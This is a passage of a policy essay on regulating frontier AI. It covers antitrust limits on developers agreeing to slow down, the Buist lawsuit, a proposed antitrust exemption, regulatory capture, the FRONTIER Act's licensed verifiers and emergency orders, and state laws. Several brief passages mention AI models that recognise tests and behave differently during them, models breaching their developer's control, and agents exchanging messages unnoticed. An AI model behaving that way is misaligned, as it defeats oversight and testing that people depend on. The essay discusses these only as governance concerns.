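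Informal approval from officials does not give companies the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Court held that this knowledge would not have made the scheme legal, because the companies had not followed the procedure Congress had set for getting immunity. The Accord's signatories can't rely on the White House's approval for immunity either.

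### Three kinds of cooperation

The main existing protection is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, the act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint ventures and standards organisations under the rule of reason. Those that notify the government are liable only for the plaintiffs' actual losses, instead of three times as much.

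Sharing threat information carries the least antitrust risk. If OpenAI's researchers tell Google's about a new jailbreak, both companies can protect their customers and neither learns the other's prices or plans, but their lawyers still worry. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, in Just Security, quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum. He said the Forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and had not discussed how to counter it at all. The NCRPA seldom helps here, because researchers who find a threat need to warn a rival the same day, before anyone can set up a formal venture and notify the government.

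Agreeing on test standards is somewhat riskier. Developers can probably design a common test for dangerous biological knowledge if each remains free to decide what to do about the results. The NCRPA covers the organisation that writes the standard, but companies that take part can still owe triple damages. Their legal risk would be greater if they agreed not to exceed the standard. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the large American carmakers, accusing them of having had an agreement since the 1950s not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt. An AI safety standard could likewise become a limit on how much safety any developer offers.

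An agreement to delay models carries by far the most antitrust risk. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training it and tells the others, who then pause work on similar models until researchers have investigated and added safeguards. Antitrust law is hardly a concern if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a court could treat a contract to pause as an output restriction. The NCRPA offers little protection because it generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' research outside their joint venture.

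| Cooperation | Likely legal test | Help from the NCRPA | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason | Little, because it is too slow | Low |
| Common tests, each company decides what follows | Rule of reason | Good for the standards body, weaker for its members | Low to moderate |
| Common tests with an agreed delay for failure | Disputed | Only for designing the tests | High |
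| General agreement to slow down | Probably per se | None | Very high |

Amodei's proposed capability checkpoints belong in the third row if companies adopt them by agreement. Developers would have a better legal argument for these checkpoints than for a general slowdown, because a model that passes the tests can go on sale immediately.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

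According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and built their case almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. Two days after Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request shows the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

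Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety but object to companies arranging it privately. This strategy is sensible after *Professional Engineers*, because the companies gain little by proving that the danger is real.

The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is whether there was an agreement. Praising Amodei's essay does not commit a company to any particular speed, and the essay asked for government help with the parts that might be illegal. OpenAI paused training in August after a breach by its own models, before Amodei published the essay. The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement, not each company's own caution, held the products back. Lehane's remark is their best lead because it suggests private meetings. If the companies only compared test methods at those meetings,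 the plaintiffs have a poor case, but notes about release dates would be serious evidence. The court had not certified a class by October 3 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

### Guidance or an exemption

The government has dealt with a similar problem before. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC issued a joint statement that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signature of a piece of malware. Companies remained nervous because the statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and in December 2015 Congress wrote the protection into law. The Just Security article, whose authors helped develop the idea for an AI exemption, recommends the same two steps for AI. It notes that companies now have less guidance because the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines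 on cooperation between competitors in late 2024.

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to create such an exemption. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes well beyond the 2015 law. It would let developers share information about six kinds of risk, including theft by China, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that people can no longer control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models to reduce those risks.

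The bill has several safeguards. Before agreeing on a delay, companies would have to tell the Department of Justice in writing which risk they meant to reduce and what they planned to restrict. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall, for example by helping a less careful developer.

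Critics could find gaps in these safeguards. Companies would have to notify the Department but would not need its approval. Their notices would be secret, so customers might never learn that a delay was coordinated. The exemption has no expiry date. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts as still illegal, but in the bill itself that list applies only to sharing information. Companies that used a delay to divide a market would still have trouble proving that safety was their only purpose, but extending the list to delays would make the limit clearer.

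Congress had not passed the exemption by early December. The legislation-tracking page *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (wtfvote.us, 2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its supporters also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow version in that bill earlier in the year. But the Senate failed to open debate on its defence bill in July, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers were still pressing for additions to the year-end version. If the exemption does not get into that version or pass separately by early January, its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

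Antitrust officials, past and present, mostly doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. An article on the legal site Mondaq collects their views. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. His division is considering new guidance. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, wrote that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under Biden, argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety.

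Most antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) similarly rejected an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

The officials are probably right that the law already allows most of what developers need for threat information and common tests. They are less convincing about legal certainty, because the Buist plaintiffs sued without waiting for the Justice Department or the FTC, and guidance from those agencies would not have stopped them. Existing law gives developers little room to agree on delays, so Kanter's distinction between legitimate collaboration and a cartel does not settle whether a delay for safety is legitimate. That decision has belonged to Congress since *Professional Engineers*.

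An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring enough technical or economic progress, share the benefits with consumers, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. Hua and Belfield explain in *AI & Antitrust* (2021) that the rules apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU and that fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. They think that developers who structure their cooperation carefully can avoid serious trouble. But the European Commission has punished agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

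### How a safety rule could protect the leaders

Ferguson's remark about moats applies to laws as well as private agreements. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule gains a few companies a lot each, while its cost is spread over millions of customers who barely notice, so the companies lobby much harder. A famous example is the US airline industry, where the Civil Aeronautics Board decided from 1938 who could fly where and at what fare. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start a major new airline and approved none.

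In AI, the simplest way to keep out newcomers is through fixed costs. Suppose audits, tests and embedded evaluators cost $40 million a year, whatever a company's size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 20 percent. If the rule drove out enough small rivals to raise the large developer's profits by $200 million, that gain would be five times its compliance costs. The large developer could therefore support the rule out of self-interest alone.

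The leaders also have the engineers, data and test results that officials need to write a standard, so the standard may describe what they already do. A newcomer with a cheaper and equally safe method would then have to pass tests designed for somebody else's product. This happened with fire safety in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic pipe. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the leading electrical code, paid for them to attend its annual meeting and had them vote against the plastic pipe, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court let the plastic pipe's manufacturer recover damages, but only years after the vote.

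Anyone can download an open model's weights, so the developer cannot monitor how people use the model, add a filter later or withdraw it. A law that required all three would in effect ban open models, even if it never mentioned them. Such a ban might be justified, since the lack of control is a real danger, but it would also remove the cheapest alternative to the leading companies' products and leave universities and small companies dependent on those products.

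The most serious worry is that a rule could concentrate power in a few companies. If it delays the release of strong models but allows their internal use, those companies could keep using systems that nobody else has, for research, trading or influencing politics. Officials who relied on them for technical advice and for the government's own AI systems would find it hard to punish them. Even if fewer developers would race less, as one of the economic models implies, society would depend on the judgment of a handful of executives, with no competitor ready to replace a company that abused its position.

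Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and look for another way to organise safety talks. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also suspect that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption companies requested as broad, although Amodei had called for a narrow one.

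The capture argument is strongest against licences, paperwork and secret agreements, and weaker against a limit on how fast frontier developers can advance. If the leader has to wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, a rival six months behind can close half the gap, provided the rule doesn't slow the rival too. Investors who wanted to protect the leader would instead prefer a rule that made it expensive to reach the frontier.

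### Ways to limit capture

Airline deregulation also suggests a remedy. In 1978 Congress began to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, but kept safety rules under a separate agency. New airlines entered the market, and flying continued to get safer. An AI regulator with no power over prices or the number of developers would have less to offer a company seeking protection from competition.

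Size thresholds reduce the burden on small developers. The proposed FRONTIER Act would base its audit duties on a company's revenue and resources. But a small company can build a dangerous model, particularly by copying a stronger one. A safer rule would require testing based on a model's capabilities and set the fee by the company's ability to pay. At 0.2 percent of revenue, the large developer in the example would pay $40 million and the small one $400,000.

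Officials can also run the talks. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competitors cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the president initiates. The Attorney General must first find that the agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive method would do. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement, and the meetings are public unless security or confidentiality requires otherwise. The Trump administration has used this procedure for munitions and nuclear energy. The procedure gives companies more protection than the NCRPA, but requires much more openness than the Schiff and Banks bill. A president friendly with the leading companies could still choose terms that suit them, although their rivals could read those terms and object.

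An open standards body would let small developers, academics and critics help write the tests. The steel pipe case shows that open membership is not enough, because the largest companies can pay to pack a meeting with people who will vote their way. To qualify under the NCRPA, a standards organisation must also balance the interests represented and allow appeals. For AI, the rules could cap frontier developers' share of the votes, for example at a quarter.

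An expiry date forces Congress to review a law. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats was meant to last ten years, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress has extended it only until December 11, 2026. Thirty-five business associations want it to run until 2035. Their campaign shows that expiry dates also have drawbacks. The beneficiaries of a law lobby to renew it, and companies hesitate to rely on protection that may end within days. An antitrust exemption for agreed delays could reasonably expire after two years, because a temporary safety measure should need less time than a permanent system for sharing information.

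### Telling a safety rule from a cartel

Customers wait longer whether companies delay for safety or for profit, so the delay alone is not evidence of its purpose. How the companies use the time is better evidence. Companies that move computing power and staff from building stronger models to testing and alignment are acting as a safety agreement requires, while companies that spend less and keep the savings are acting like a cartel.

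Investigators can also look for signs of collusion in the prices of existing models. A danger in an unreleased model gives companies no reason to charge more for one that has been on sale for a year. If prices rise soon after a joint delay, investigators should read the companies' messages. The rise alone would not prove collusion, because weaker competition or higher costs can also raise prices.

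A safety agreement that delays releases should name a danger, specify a test that would show the danger is under control, and end when a model passes. Any developer whose model passes should be free to release it, even if the developer never joined the agreement. An agreement with a fixed date and no test would be suspicious, and so would one that punished a member for being safer than the rest.

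Test results can show whether a standard favours the people who wrote it. Suppose all 20 models from leading companies pass a test, while 12 of 20 from newcomers fail. The leaders' models may really be safer, or the test may favour their methods. Evaluators could find out by testing the models without knowing who made them, then checking whether the models that failed behave worse than those that passed in independent attacks or in use.

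Finally, legislators can offer companies the delay they ask for without the advantages a cartel would want. The companies would have to publish their notices, let outsiders write the tests, accept an expiry date and remain liable for any harm. A developer that wants time for safety research would lose little by accepting these terms, so one that refused the delay unless its notices stayed secret would have to explain why.

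## Statutes, licensed auditors and the power to block a release

A statute can turn one developer's safety practice into a common rule without an agreement between rivals, so it avoids the antitrust problem. Like a voluntary agreement, it works only if it covers every developer that could cause a disaster, somebody can detect breaches, and the penalty outweighs the gain from cheating.

### Four designs

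| Design | Who decides if a model is safe enough | What triggers action | Penalty | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer | A new model or an accident | Fines for missing or false reports | Vague promises |
| Licensed private auditors | An auditor, under official supervision | A fixed schedule or new signs of danger | Fines for the developer, loss of licence for the auditor | Auditors win clients by being lenient |
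| Government testing | Officials, who can object to a release | A model above a set size or capability | An order to fix or withdraw the model | Too few experts, and models that behave better in tests |
| Approval before release | A regulator | The developer's application | No sales without approval | Long delays, or reliance on the company's own experts |

Disclosure rules are the least burdensome form of regulation. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the developers write those frameworks themselves, so a company can make violations less likely by committing to less.

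Government testing and approval differ most when officials are slow. A developer whose model is only subject to testing can release it unless officials object, while one that needs approval has to wait. Both systems depend on tests that predict how a product behaves in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI model that can recognise a test might also pass by behaving differently during it, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

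Aviation is the usual model for approval. American airlines can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the manufacturer has shown that the design is safe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. In his essay on AI policy, Amodei models his proposed tests on the FAA. He would let the government block or reverse a release only over dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research.

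The FAA's record also shows how approval can fail. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and FAA officials did not fully understand the plane's flight-control software. That software pushed down the noses of two planes, which crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would be at least as short of experts. It would also have a harder job, because engineers know much more about why aircraft crash than researchers know about why AI models misbehave.

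### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The most detailed federal proposal combines disclosure with licensed auditors and adds an emergency power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its duties increase with the company's size, measured over the previous 36 months:

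| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, regularly report risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Accept continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

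A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending conditions. One that spent $20 billion secretly trying to build superintelligence and sold nothing would be an ordinary frontier developer, and would not have to publish a framework or admit an auditor. If it never released a model, it would have to report only serious incidents. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue condition for companies that spend the most.

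### What counts as a catastrophe

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

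The damage must come from a "single incident". If a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, it would do $2 billion of damage, but a court that treated each theft as a separate incident would not find a catastrophe. A fall in share prices also doesn't count as property damage.

The standard requires developers to reduce catastrophic risk only until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The developer discussed earlier has an expected harm of $10 billion a year, which a $3 billion safeguard would halve. If its model brings society $50 billion a year in benefits, it meets the standard without the safeguard. A better standard would also require every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs.

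### Verifiers and the idea of regulatory markets

An outside auditor would check each year whether a very large developer had followed its own framework. An independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would assess whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. It could see unredacted records, examine systems and question staff, and it would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

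The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

This system resembles the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to make sure companies meet it. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. One regulator might rely on long tests before release and another on constant monitoring afterward. Companies would prefer whichever method cost them less, and the government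 would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

Regulatory markets are meant to address Hayek's objection that officials know too little. Officials settle the political question of how much risk is acceptable, and competition produces ways to stay below that level. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it doesn't write one testing method into law.

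### Auditors who compete by being lenient

A company that can choose its regulator may choose an easy one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the bonds they made from mortgages, and an agency that gave a low rating could lose the next job to a competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006.

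More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied corporate bond ratings as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more of the market, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately.

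An AI verifier could face the same choice. Suppose a client pays it $30 million a year and will leave after a strict report. If the verifier's licence is worth $500 million, leniency pays unless it raises the chance of losing the licence by more than 6 percentage points. Officials who wait for a disaster before revoking licences won't create that much risk. A model with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, so a careless verifier could keep a clean record that whole time. Hadfield and Clark's scheme therefore works better for self-driving cars, which crash often enough to measure, than for preventing rare catastrophes.

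The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against this. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings, and must revoke the verifier's licence if models it passed turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had warned the developer and recommended an adequate remedy. However, the developer still chooses its verifier, and the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Auditors might refuse the work without this protection, since none could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, but it means that the main risk for a lenient verifier is losing its licence.

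An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a stronger remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were about 80 percent less likely to record a factory as meeting the standard when it did not. These factories then reduced their pollution.

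Random assignment would be easy to add to the FRONTIER Act, but it would weaken the competition that regulatory markets depend on, because a verifier with better methods would win no extra clients. The government could keep some of that competition by assigning more work to verifiers whose findings hold up when rechecked. Companies would probably resist. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate complex bonds, but Congress replaced the plan with a study, and banks continued to choose their own rating agencies.

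### Incidents, fines and emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The breach of Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the term.

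The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A company with poor monitoring learns later, so its deadline is also later. One team at OpenAI noticed its agents exchanging messages weeks before the breach, and lawyers could argue about what the company as a whole knew at that point. The reporting duty works best alongside minimum standards for monitoring, which the Under Secretary could set.

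Most violations would cost up to $1 million for each day they continued. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that is a little under 2 percent of daily revenue. This is enough to make the developer file a report, but perhaps not enough to make it give up a valuable lead.

The strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison matters because a month of fines would total at most $300 million, which a company might be willing to pay to get ahead of its competitors.

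When experts disagree about a new model's safety, aviation-style approval keeps it off the market, while a system of emergency orders allows it to stay on the market until the Secretary has grounds to stop it. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this could include a serious risk that exists today even if the disaster might be years away, but the companies would surely argue in court for a narrower reading.

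The decision would also rest with a political appointee. The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary but can overrule the advice, and might go easy on a company that the president likes or punish a disfavoured one. Several provisions limit these dangers. Congress receives every order within three days, the public sees final orders with secrets removed, and a developer can challenge a final order in court. None of these would help if the Secretary refused to act.

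### California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

States have moved faster than Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as variations on one template. All three focus on developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year, and require published safety frameworks and incident reports.

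| Law | In force | Required outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Yearly, from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | None before release | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
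| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Yearly for large developers, continuing for very large ones | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |

The state fines are tiny for the leading companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour. New York's original law allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million. New York is stricter about reporting deadlines, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

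The most important new duty is the audit that Illinois added. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes it as a move from transparency to verification. But like the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, it checks whether a company has complied. It gives companies no reason to write a more demanding framework and may encourage some to write a weaker one.

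The EU AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer has to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer largely judges its own work, but the European Commission can run its own evaluation and can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation and large enough to affect a decision about a release.

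### Who gets the last word, Congress or the states?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how people use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target of this ban.

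The July bill's ban has no expiry date. The three-year limit that some press accounts describe was in an earlier discussion draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that this June draft would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. The July bill blocks fewer kinds of law. Its ban would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. For up to a year, California could no longer enforce its own requirement and the federal one would not yet apply.

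A single national law spares developers from following many sets of rules, but it also prevents states from improving on one another's laws, as Illinois did when it added audits to California's template. Howell (2024), in *Competition in AI Regulation*, argues that early agreement on a single set of rules is the worst outcome for a new industry, because nobody yet knows which rules work. She was objecting to the EU's influence on the rest of the world, and she favours voluntary standards, but the same reasoning counts against a permanent federal ban on stricter state laws.

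The November elections have since changed control of Congress. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. They cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Under that version, a state could demand incident reports within 24 hours, which the July bill would forbid. The rewrite would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement.

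Keeping stronger state laws also carries a risk. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so one state's mistake could affect the whole country. That state could still repeal its own rule, however, while a federal ceiling would prevent states from strengthening a weak federal rule.

Other bills use different designs. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's proposal for government testing led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Representative Ted Lieu's proposal to let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down after certain catastrophic incidents. The Sanders and Casar bill goes furthest. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence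 ban*, the bill would stop work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place.

Democrats can't pass any of these alone. They need four Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate, and if Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. His executive order on AI rules out mandatory licensing before release, so aviation-style approval is the least likely of these designs to become law while he is president. Disclosure and audits have better prospects. Democratic Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already support them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But the Associated Press reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed on which core ideas to adopt or whether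 to override state laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled in September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Laws that age faster than they pass

Many critics of regulation think Congress will always be too late. The FRONTIER Act's timetable supports that view. Suppose Congress passed it on July 1, 2027. The Under Secretary would have until the end of December to write rules for licensing verifiers. If the first licence came three months later, very large developers would have until March 2029 to hire a verifier, and its first report might not arrive until September 2029.

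Laws can also go out of date. Suppose a dangerous model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to get the same result. Two years later, an equally dangerous model would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations and fall outside the FRONTIER Act. The bill allows the Under Secretary to raise the threshold but not to lower it. The European Commission can change its threshold in either direction.

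AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Amodei held a similar view before he came to favour binding tests. He feared that an early law would impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers.

Congress can avoid much of the problem by putting the goal in the statute and leaving the methods to people who can revise them. The FRONTIER Act does this in part by requiring the Under Secretary to review the requirements for safety frameworks every year and to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The power to issue emergency orders doesn't depend on any of these rules and would exist from the day the bill became law.

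Flexible goals have their own drawback, because compliance with them is harder to judge. Anyone can check whether a company used more than 10²⁶ operations, but two honest verifiers could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, and a company would hire the more optimistic one. Congress could limit this by having officials publish minimum tests that every verifier must run, and replace those tests as models learn to pass them without becoming safer.

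## How a limit on the pace of development could be set and checked

A rule on pace limits how quickly models improve, even if every one of them passes its safety tests. Under a rule on safeguards, by contrast, a developer that has taken the precautions required for one model can build the next as fast as it likes.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, explains why passing tests may not be enough. He compares a plan to stop once a model looks dangerous to driving toward a cliff and braking near the edge with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves can also take a company's discoveries before it has deployed anything dangerous.

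A limit on the pace of development has to cover models that a company has not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts that include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A limit on releases would not have affected any of the three, even though Anthropic could use them to build their successors.

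Officials also have to choose what to measure. Whatever they choose, developers will have a reason to make progress in ways the measure misses.

### Training compute

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act identify frontier models by training compute, the number of operations used to train them. A developer knows roughly what this number will be before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips, their running time and the electricity they used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says such thresholds are fairly easy to measure but are an imperfect proxy for risk, because they can miss small dangerous models and include large harmless ones.

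On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that weaken the case for compute thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than extra compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The largest Claude models may still have used more, according to a reply to backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post.

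If the compute needed for a given result fell by two thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations would slow progress but not stop it.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs, the level the EU already uses. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He also says the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the higher threshold. But at the rate of improvement in the example, better methods would cancel out a tenfold cut in about two years. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which developers to inspect than for limiting the pace of development.

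### How a company divides its computing power

A law could instead limit the share of computing power that a developer uses to make its models more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, suggests that developers use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

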